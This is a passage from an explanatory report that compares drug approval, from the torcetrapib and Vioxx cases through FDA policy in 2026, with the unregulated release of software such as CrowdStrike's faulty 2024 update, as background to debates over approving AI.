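Pfizer planned to apply for approval in late 2007, but ILLUMINATE was due to run until 2009, so the application would probably have relied at least partly on cholesterol levels and pictures of arteries. It is impossible to know whether the FDA would have approved torcetrapib on that evidence. The trial kept the drug from going on sale because the harm was large enough to show up early.

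### The odds and the price

Torcetrapib's failure was expensive but not unusual. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports the share of drugs that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023, using figures from the data company Citeline. The last column below is calculated from those rates.

| Stage | Share that pass | Drugs that enter the stage for each one approved |
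|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47% | 15 |
| Phase 2 | 28% | 7 |
| Phase 3 | 55% | 2 |
| Regulatory review | 92% | 1.1 |

Overall, 6.7 percent of drugs that start phase 1 reach the market. The figure was 10.4 percent in 2014, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. It ranges from 4.5 percent for respiratory diseases to 19.1 percent for blood disorders, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that success rates across the industry did not change in 2025, while development times grew longer. Small companies that used AI to help develop their drugs did much better than their peers in phase 1, where 75 percent of the drugs succeeded, but no better in phase 2. The number of such drugs is still small.

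Estimates of these rates vary with who makes them. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) warned that earlier estimates came from fairly small samples in industry-maintained databases. Using records on more than 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015, they estimated an overall success rate of about 14 percent. Companies also drop drugs that seem unlikely to make money because a rival is ahead, so a failure doesn't always mean that the drug was dangerous or useless.

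Regulators reject few of the drugs submitted to them. Nearly all failures come earlier, when a company sees its own trial results and abandons the drug, as Pfizer did with torcetrapib. Counting the FDA's rejections would therefore greatly understate the effect of requiring trials.

Researchers disagree about how much all this costs. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues at Tufts University put the average at $2.56 billion per approved drug, a figure that *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* and many other papers repeat. In 2020 Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated a median of about $1 billion and a mean of about $1.3 billion. Other published estimates go as low as $318 million, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

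Both teams included the cost of failed drugs and the cost of capital, which is what investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Both set the cost of capital at 10.5 percent a year, so a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71. This makes both estimates much higher than the cash that companies spend, but it does not explain the gap between them.

The samples explain more of it. DiMasi's team used confidential figures from ten drug companies on 106 drugs, which outsiders cannot check. Wouters's team used public financial reports, but could find usable figures for only 63 of the 355 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. Many of the 63 came from small companies, because large ones rarely report what they spent on a single drug. Small companies often work on rare diseases, where trials have fewer patients and cost less. The assumed failure rate matters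 too. A company starts 15 drugs for each one approved at Citeline's success rate, but seven at Wong and colleagues' rate.

Both estimates include spending that regulation doesn't cause. Part of the money goes on laboratory research that a company would need to do under any law, and a careful company would run some trials even if nobody required them. The cost of the approval rule is the extra testing and delay it causes, which is harder to measure than the total cost.

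## Rofecoxib and the first COVID-19 vaccine: what approval misses, delays and costs

Torcetrapib never reached pharmacies, but rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, passed its trials, and the FDA approved it on May 20, 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after more than five years on sale, because it caused heart attacks and strokes.

### Heart attacks that looked ordinary

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes. Blocking one of them, COX-2, relieves pain, but blocking the other can cause ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib acts mainly on COX-2, so Merck hoped it would not harm the stomach.

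Merck compared rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, in a trial called VIGOR. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that rofecoxib worked about as well as naproxen and caused roughly half as much serious damage to the gut. But *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that 0.5 percent of the patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen, which works out to about 20 people and 4 people.

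VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The researchers favoured the second explanation, since naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does. To explain the whole difference between the two groups, naproxen would have had to prevent four heart attacks in five, while aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. But there were only 24 heart attacks in all, so the true difference could have been much smaller. A trial against a placebo would have shown which explanation was right.

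Merck sent the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000. Scientists urged the agency to ask for more trials, but it only required Merck to add precautions to the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The warning about heart attacks and strokes appeared in April 2002. That year, researchers who included unpublished VIGOR data from FDA reports found a significant increase in serious clotting events, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

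The answer came from APPROVe, a trial Merck ran to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon. Patients on rofecoxib had about twice as many heart attacks as those on a placebo, according to *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS*. The extra risk became clear after 18 months of treatment, longer than many trials last.

Nobody knows how many people rofecoxib harmed. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* estimates 1.3 million extra heart attacks or strokes, by applying the excess rate in the APPROVe trial, 16 per 1,000 patients, to the 80 million people who took the drug. This is probably too high, because many people took rofecoxib for much less time than the patients in the trial. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused around 100,000 cardiovascular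 events in the United States. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that 40,000 to 60,000 of them were fatal. About 20 million Americans took the drug, so the 2005 estimate amounts to 5 events per 1,000 users. At that rate, there would have been about 400,000 events worldwide.

Post-market surveillance was slow to pick this up because it relies mainly on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. *Early Identification* estimates that they fail to report more than 90 percent of the serious ones, and they are especially likely to miss harms that are also common without the drug, such as heart attacks. At the rate seen in APPROVe, a doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib would have seen less than one extra heart attack or stroke over the length of the trial. Finding such a harm requires comparing users of the drug with similar people who do not take it.

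Congress responded in 2007 by giving the FDA broad power to order trials of drugs already on sale and telling it to build a system, now called Sentinel, that searches insurance claims and medical records for unusual rates of illness. The patients in these records were not randomly assigned to drugs, so comparing them can mislead in the same way as the early evidence on HDL.

In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits over rofecoxib. Documents from the litigation showed that the company had manipulated data to play down the risks, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*. A journal article on another Merck trial had left out some of the deaths. The article's first author said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and written the first draft.

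### Eleven months to a vaccine

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. On December 11 the FDA authorised emergency use of a vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech. It was the first messenger RNA product to reach the public. Messenger RNA carries genetic instructions, which in this vaccine make the body's cells produce a protein from the virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it.

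The main trial had 43,548 participants. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* reports 8 cases of COVID-19 among 17,411 people in the vaccine group and 162 among 17,511 in the placebo group. The rates were 0.046 and 0.925 percent, so the vaccine reduced the risk of COVID-19 by 95 percent. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 90.3 to 97.6 percent for this reduction.

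Pfizer saved time by running the phases together. A drug company usually finishes one phase and studies the results before planning the next. Pfizer and BioNTech wrote a single plan for phases 1, 2 and 3, and the study began on April 29, as *Vaccine Development against COVID-19* describes. The large trial started in July, and the companies later raised its planned enrollment from 30,000 to 44,000 people.

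The companies also began making doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked, and would have had to throw them away if it failed. In July the US government promised $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses, provided the FDA allowed their use. That guaranteed a buyer for a vaccine that worked. A failure would have cost money but not harmed patients' health.

The pandemic shortened the trial, because researchers can measure a vaccine's effect only once enough people have fallen ill. Nearly 1 percent of the placebo group fell ill within a few months. If the virus had spread a tenth as fast, Pfizer would have needed ten times as many participants, or ten times as long, to count the same 170 cases.

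Regulators sped up their own work through rolling review, reading each part of the evidence as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation on November 20, and the FDA granted it three weeks later.

The trial kept the random assignment, placebo group and blinding that made ILLUMINATE believable, and it was far larger than a typical phase 3 trial. But the FDA gave up long follow-up and had safety data for a median of about two months, according to *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that people in the placebo group could have the vaccine after authorisation, which made a long-term comparison impossible.

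A trial of this size could still miss rare harms. About 21,700 participants received the vaccine, so by the rule of three, a harm with no cases among them could affect as many as 1 person in 7,200. The vaccine turned out to cause heart inflammation in a small number of people, mostly young men. Israeli officials noticed the cases in the spring of 2021, and the FDA added a warning that June. The harm was recognized much faster than rofecoxib's, partly because doctors notice and report heart inflammation in a healthy teenager a few days after an injection.

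### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Most medicines do not get the money and attention that the COVID-19 vaccine did. Critics of the FDA argue that its usual caution causes more deaths than it prevents, because patients die without useful drugs that are still in trials or under review, or that companies never develop. Opponents of approval for AI make a similar argument about delay.

The classic study, the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), found that American companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, after the law began to require proof that drugs work.

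To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, *N\**, which grows with sales of prescriptions and spending on doctors. Each year they close a fraction *k* of the gap between that number and the number already there, *N*, by introducing *n* = *k*(*N\** − *N*) new drugs. When he fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962, *k* was about two-thirds and the model explained 80 percent of the variation. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than companies introduced.

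Peltzman then weighed the benefits of the missing drugs against the money patients saved by not buying useless ones. He estimated that the law's net cost to patients was equal to that of a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. The estimate was in money, not lives, and he dealt with drug safety in a separate study.

According to the pharmacologist William Wardell, American companies introduced 1.13 new drugs for each British one in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 from 1966 to 1971. Wardell helped to popularise the term "drug lag" for the time Americans waited for medicines already on sale abroad. Beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, became the standard example. The estimated cost of developing a drug also rose, to $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

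But the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model attributes this earlier fall to market conditions and predicts a recovery, but it is based on only 15 years of data. Thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more careful under any law. Britain also set up its own drug safety committee after thalidomide, which weakens the British comparison.

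Even so, the law probably had a large effect. The British comparison implies that it cut the number of new drugs by 54 percent, not far from the 66 percent that Peltzman's model gives for the same years.

Some of the missing drugs were no loss. Companies also introduced far fewer combinations and copies of existing drugs, about 94 a year compared with 298 before. Panalba, the antibiotic combination that failed the Drug Efficacy Study, was a product of this kind. But the number of entirely new drugs, which include almost all the important breakthroughs, fell nearly as steeply. Peltzman reached the same conclusion when he used expert ratings of the drugs instead of sales.

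A more recent paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, applies this reasoning to the pandemic and concludes that faster vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. That supports speeding up trials and reviews when a disease is killing many people, but not skipping the trials, since without them nobody would have known which vaccines worked.

### AIDS and accelerated approval

In the 1980s people with AIDS argued against delays in drug approval. Most expected to die within a few years, so a drug that might be useless or toxic was still worth trying. In October 1988 more than a thousand activists, led by the group ACT UP, protested at the FDA's headquarters and demanded earlier access to experimental drugs.

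In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measure "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if they fail. For HIV drugs, the surrogate was at first the number of certain immune cells in the blood. In the mid-1990s, combinations of HIV drugs, several of which the FDA had approved this way, sharply reduced deaths from AIDS.

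Biogen stopped two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in March 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. A later analysis found that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. None of the FDA's outside advisers thought the positive trial was enough to show that the drug worked. The FDA still approved it in June 2021 because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's.

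Three of the advisers resigned. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for the drug. In trials, many patients who took it had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, usually without symptoms. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial, but the company dropped the drug in 2024 without completing one, so patients never learned whether it helped. Another drug that removes amyloid, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a large trial. Amyloid may therefore have some value as a surrogate, but nobody had shown that in 2021.

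Many cancer drugs also lack confirmation that they help patients live longer or better. Ian Liu and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2024 that, of 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, fewer than half had shown such a benefit in confirmatory trials after more than five years. Accelerated approval at least requires a confirmatory trial. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular ones that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogates.

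Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in late 2022. The FDA can now require a company to start its confirmatory trial before the drug is approved, and can more quickly withdraw a drug whose benefit has not been confirmed.

### How strict should a trial be?

The AIDS activists were arguing that the right standard of proof depends on the disease. Trials usually allow a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck, whether it treats a fatal cancer or a mild illness. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) instead calculates, for each disease, the chance that would do the least total harm.

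Suppose *N* people have the disease and a trial puts *n* people in each of two groups. Let *α* be the chance that a useless drug passes and *β* the chance that a working drug fails. Each person who takes a useless drug suffers harm *c*₁ from side effects, and each person denied a working drug suffers harm *c*₂ from the disease. If half of the drugs that companies test work, the expected harm is

½ × [*N* *c*₁ *α* + *N* *c*₂ *β* + *n*(*c*₁ + *γ* *N* *c*₂)]

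The last term is the harm done by the trial itself. If the drug is useless, the people who take it in the trial suffer its side effects. If it works, a larger trial makes everyone with the disease wait longer for it. Montazerhodjat and Lo set *γ* at 0.00004, so each extra person per group adds harm equal to 0.004 percent of the harm of rejecting a good drug.

They took *c*₂ from official figures on deaths and disability, on a scale where 1 means death, and set *c*₁ at 0.07 for every drug. A computer can then find the *n* and *α* that make the total as small as possible. These are some of the results:

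| Disease | Harm of the disease (*c*₂) | Best chance of passing a useless drug (*α*) | People per group (*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

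The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives optimal false-positive limits of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer drugs and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer drugs. By these figures, the usual limit of 2.5 percent is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lax for milder ones.

The size of the difference depends on the ratio *c*₁/*c*₂. Under the formula, for a trial of a given size, the FDA should approve a drug when the results are at least *c*₁/*c*₂ times as likely if the drug works as if it is useless. For prostate cancer the ratio is 1.4, so the results must be somewhat more likely with a working drug. For pancreatic cancer it is about 0.1, so the FDA should approve the drug unless the results are more than about ten times as likely with a useless one. The threshold for HIV is fairly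 strict because the data are from 2010, when good treatments existed. It would have been much looser with the death rates of 1988.

Under the model's assumption that half of the drugs tested work, a threshold of 27.9 percent means that about 22 percent of approved pancreatic cancer drugs would be useless. If only one in ten works, that figure rises to 72 percent. Looser rules could lower the success rate, because companies would have more reason to test drugs that are unlikely to work. The model also leaves out money, and it uses the same figure for side effects whether a drug is mild or highly toxic. A later model described by the UCLA Anderson Review uses 14 factors for each disease, including whether a better treatment may soon come up for review.

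### The FDA in 2026

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its head of vaccines and biological drugs, Vinay Prasad, announced that one main trial plus supporting evidence, already a legal option, would replace two trials as the agency's default. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) argue that researchers now know much more about how a drug works before they test it, and that two badly designed trials prove less than one good one. A main trial also costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years. They accept that requiring two trials is a powerful guard against useless drugs passing by luck. Of 10,000 useless drugs, about 250 would pass one trial but only 6 would pass two.

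By Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculation, requiring two trials is too strict for every disease in the table, because it lets through only 0.06 percent of useless drugs. But that calculation accounts only for chance. A second trial, run by other doctors on other patients, can also expose a mistake in the first, as the two aducanumab trials suggest. A single trial also tests the drug on fewer patients, so side effects are easier to miss, which matters most for drugs that millions will take. An industry source quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* worried that for diabetes or high cholesterol, even one large trial may not show all the risks.

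The change is smaller than it sounds. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, since 2017, approvals had most commonly been supported by one study.

In June the FDA published draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The agency asks a company with one trial for either a highly persuasive result or strong supporting evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. It also says the 2.5 percent threshold may be too lenient when there was little reason to expect the drug to work, and it allows a looser threshold in some circumstances. The FDA is therefore moving some way towards adjusting the standard to each case, though it gives no formula for doing so.

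The draft is not binding, and Makary, the policy's main advocate, left in May. In July, RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reported a retreat from some of what Makary had announced. A December trade column, Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, still treats one trial as the FDA's standard.

Makary also tried to shorten reviews. In June 2025 the FDA announced "national priority vouchers", which were meant to cut the review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two. The legal standard for approval stayed the same. The agency gave out 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). Peter Stein, who once ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs,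 called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", as RAPS's *DIA* reported from a conference in Philadelphia.

A drug could qualify for a voucher because it was affordable or because its maker moved production to the United States, and critics also suspected the FDA of rewarding companies that had met President Trump's demands on prices. Reuters reported in November that the FDA had shelved the programme. The health department denies this, but the FDA has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left.

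Ordinary reviews need enough reviewers. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November, after a mass departure of staff in 2025, and that the shortage was affecting drug companies. The agency still had no permanent commissioner.

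## The CrowdStrike failure: how ordinary software is released

A software company can change its product on millions of computers within minutes, and outside a few fields such as aviation and medicine, no agency reviews the change first. Shortly after 4 a.m. UTC on July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a new file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the release as part of regular operations. Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed operations and some emergency call centres lost service.

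CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed each time they restarted, before they could download a correction. Technicians had to delete the file from those computers by hand. It took until July 29 for about 99 percent of Falcon's Windows installations to come back online.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

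Falcon runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it looks for signs of an attack. An error there can crash the whole computer. The crashes repeated because Falcon starts early each time the computer boots.

CrowdStrike occasionally updates Falcon by releasing a new version of the program. Much more often, it sends out small content files containing patterns for the existing version to look for in the computer's activity.

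CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a version of the program released that February, which could handle a new type of pattern. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the program then did not need to look up the missing value.

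CrowdStrike had tested the new type by hand and with 12 automated test cases, but every pattern in the automated tests had a wildcard in the 21st field. The new type also passed a stress test, and the first few content files that used it worked on customers' computers, but those files had wildcards in that field too. The tests left out the inputs most likely to cause a failure, much as a drug trial might leave out the patients most likely to be harmed.

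One of the patterns released on July 19 required a specific value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's Content Validator, a program that checked each file before release, passed the file because it was written on the mistaken assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. When Falcon looked for the 21st value, it read memory past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

Ordinary precautions, such as running the finished file on a test machine or sending it to a few customers first, would have limited the damage. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It sent content files to everyone at once because they were meant to counter new attacks quickly. CrowdStrike has since begun to test every new pattern, release content files in stages and let customers decide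 when to install them.

Falcon had also passed an outside test. Microsoft certifies each new version of the program, using the content files that exist at the time. Later files need no certificate because CrowdStrike classes them as configuration data, not code. A software approval rule that covered only new versions would therefore miss a file like the one that caused the failure, while a rule that covered every file would make customers wait for protection against attacks already under way.

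### The losses

Parametrix, a company that insures against computer outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses. The estimate doesn't include losses at smaller companies or in the rest of the world.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. In a securities filing, it put its loss at about $500 million, according to Intelligize's *Delta Loudly Leads Companies Smarting from CrowdStrike Outage*. That is $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra expenses, less about $50 million saved on fuel. Delta is suing to recover the money, so it has a reason to estimate high. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame much of the loss on Delta's outdated systems, and other airlines did recover faster.

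No regulator had to review the file before CrowdStrike released it, and none could have blocked the release. The US Department of Transportation opened an investigation afterwards, but it was into why Delta took so long to recover (Fortune, 2024). The department has since closed it, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

### How software companies test

Most large software companies test far more than the law requires. Programmers write automated tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and check the result. They repeat these tests whenever someone changes the code. The tests take little time or effort to run, but they catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for.

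Companies therefore also use staged release. They send a new version to a small share of users, watch for crashes and complaints, and then widen access or roll back to the old version. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to one in a thousand of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, it would have crashed about 8,500 of them.

The rule of three applies here as it does to drugs. If 8,500 computers run an update without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,800, which would mean some 3,000 crashes among 8.5 million computers. For most software that is tolerable, because the company can fix the bug and users can restart. The method works poorly for harm that nobody notices at once. The Heartbleed bug, a flaw in a widely used encryption program, caused no crashes but let attackers steal passwords and keys for two years before researchers found it in 2014.

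The closest thing to a clinical trial in software is the A/B experiment, in which a company randomly assigns users to the old version or a new one and compares what they do. In a 2017 *Harvard Business Review* article, Ron Kohavi, then at Microsoft, and Stefan Thomke reported that Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft each ran more than 10,000 such experiments a year. In one, Microsoft changed how its search engine Bing displayed the headlines of advertisements. A manager had considered the idea unimportant, and it had waited for months, but it raised revenue by 12 percent.

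Only 10 to 20 percent of experiments at Google and Bing had positive results, according to Kohavi and Thomke. Experienced engineers are evidently poor at predicting which changes will help, much like the doctors who prescribed ineffective drugs before 1962. Software companies ran these experiments without being ordered to, because they had a commercial reason to find out which changes worked.

ILLUMINATE, Pfizer's torcetrapib trial, was believable because it had random assignment and a comparison group. An A/B experiment has both, and often many more participants. But a trial like ILLUMINATE counts deaths and heart attacks, whereas an A/B experiment usually counts clicks, purchases, time spent or crashes over a few weeks. Some of these are weak surrogate endpoints for the user's benefit. For example, people may spend more time on an app because it is useful or because they find it hard to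 stop.

The company also judges its own experiment. It chooses the measure, sees the results as they come in and does not have to publish them, whereas an independent board monitored deaths in Pfizer's trial. Users seldom know they are taking part. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts with positive or negative words from the news feeds of 689,003 people to learn whether emotions spread between users. They did, but very slightly, with affected users writing about one fewer emotional word per thousand. When Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014, many users were angry that nobody had asked them. Facebook had treated their acceptance of its terms of use as consent. American rules on informed consent cover drug trials and federally funded research, but generally not a company's experiments on its own website.

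### Why the law left software alone

No single software disaster forced Congress to act the way Elixir Sulfanilamide did for drugs, and several features of the law and of software kept most software claims out of court.

The first obstacle to compensation is usually the contract. M.A. Mortenson, a building contractor, bid $1.95 million too little for a job because of a bug in its bidding program. The maker, Timberline, already knew of the bug and had sent some other customers a corrected version. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court nevertheless enforced the licence, which limited compensation to the price of the software. A commentator told Security Management that most security companies' contracts similarly exclude or cap damages, so a customer that wins may spend more on the case than it recovers.

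People with no contract can sue for negligence, but American courts are reluctant to award damages when the loss is purely financial, with no injury or damaged property. Most software failures cause this kind of loss. One reason for the courts' reluctance is that financial losses have no obvious limit. A cancelled flight costs money for the airline, the passenger, the hotel the passenger had booked and the client the passenger was going to meet.

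Product liability would be easier to prove, because it can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. But American law has traditionally limited it to tangible products, and many courts have treated software as a service or as information. This is changing. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product only where her claims concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed.

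Software is also easy to repair. A company can send every customer a correction overnight, while a drug maker cannot undo a heart attack that its drug caused. It is therefore reasonable to tolerate more bugs in a word processor than defects in a pill, and this is probably the best argument for having let companies release ordinary software without approval. The argument is weaker where software controls something that cannot wait for a correction, or where a faulty update disables the computer that needs one.

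Finally, the American constitution may protect code as speech. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption programs as weapons, so the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish one online. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the rule was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rule before the rehearing took place. In 2001 another appeals court ruled that code is speech but that the government may still regulate what the code does, and it upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. These decisions do not prevent safety regulation of software, but they give opponents of AI approval a constitutional argument.

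### The lawsuits against CrowdStrike

Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike for the cost of hotels, new tickets and missed work. The US District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025) dismissed the case, so the company did not need to defend its testing. The court ruled that the Airline Deregulation Act, a 1978 law that stops states from regulating airlines' prices and services, overrode the passengers' claims (Bloomberg Tax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, 2025). The Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal on May 20 in a one-word opinion. The passengers then asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*, 2026). A separate suit by CrowdStrike's investors failed in January 2026.

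Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, alleging that the company skipped basic testing and staged release, and forced the file onto Delta's computers although the airline had not enabled automatic updates. On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of the case proceed, including a claim of gross negligence, as Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports. Ellerbe cited Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error.

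Delta needs to prove gross negligence, which is much more serious than ordinary carelessness, because Georgia courts generally do not let a contract limit liability for it. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim before the ruling. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit damages to single-digit millions of dollars even if Delta wins, which would be less than 2 percent of what Delta says it lost.

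In June 2026, nearly two years after the outage, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that the two sides were still gathering evidence. It described its settlement offers to other customers as "immaterial" and fully covered by insurance. By the end of April 2026, the company's legal and other costs from the outage had reached about $196 million after insurance, based on this report and the annual figures in CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. That total, much of which went to lawyers and advisers, excludes the free services CrowdStrike gave customers to keep them. It is under 4 percent of Parametrix's estimate of losses at the largest American companies alone.

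Liability should have worked unusually well in this case, because CrowdStrike is rich, its fault was undisputed, and the victims knew whom to blame. The stock market reacted faster than the courts, and CrowdStrike's shares lost more than a third of their value in about two weeks, although they recovered within a year. The outage gave the company a strong reason to improve its testing, but the prospect of lawsuits had not been enough to make it test the file on one computer beforehand.

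### New duties in Europe

The European Union has made it easier to sue over software. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after that date. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was not careless, and its licence terms cannot exclude that liability. It is also liable for defects that its updates introduce. If the technology is so complex that it would be excessively difficult for a victim to prove a defect, a court can presume there was one.

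The directive would not have helped Delta. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. It does not cover purely financial losses, or property and data used only for work. The directive settles that software is a product, but claims for the largest losses from the CrowdStrike outage still depend on contracts and national law.

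The Cyber Resilience Act regulates software before harm occurs. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, and its main duties take effect on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable weaknesses, and provide security updates for at least five years in most cases. Authorities can order a company to withdraw an unsafe product and fine it up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

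One part of the Act already applies. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report later. This is a form of post-market surveillance, with firmer deadlines than the system of voluntary reports from doctors, which failed to reveal rofecoxib's heart attack risk.

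Neither law requires a company to get government approval for ordinary software. The European Commission expects that, under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers will assess about nine in ten products themselves and declare that they comply. Some sensitive products, such as firewalls and systems that detect intruders, will need an assessment by an outside body, and Falcon may be among them. But a security update that doesn't change a product's purpose generally needs no new assessment, so a company could still send a file like CrowdStrike's to all its customers without showing it to anyone first.

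## Therac-25, the Boeing 737 MAX and AI medical devices: software that needs approval

The United States requires reviews of software in medicine and aviation, but these reviews have not always worked. The Therac-25 radiation machine and the Boeing 737 MAX both passed review and later killed people.

### A radiation machine without interlocks

The Therac-25 treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, brought it to market in late 1982, and eleven North American clinics each installed one. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three died from the effects.

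The machine made X-rays by firing electrons at a target, which required a beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam fired with the target out of the way, it would hit the patient directly. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, whatever the computer did. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

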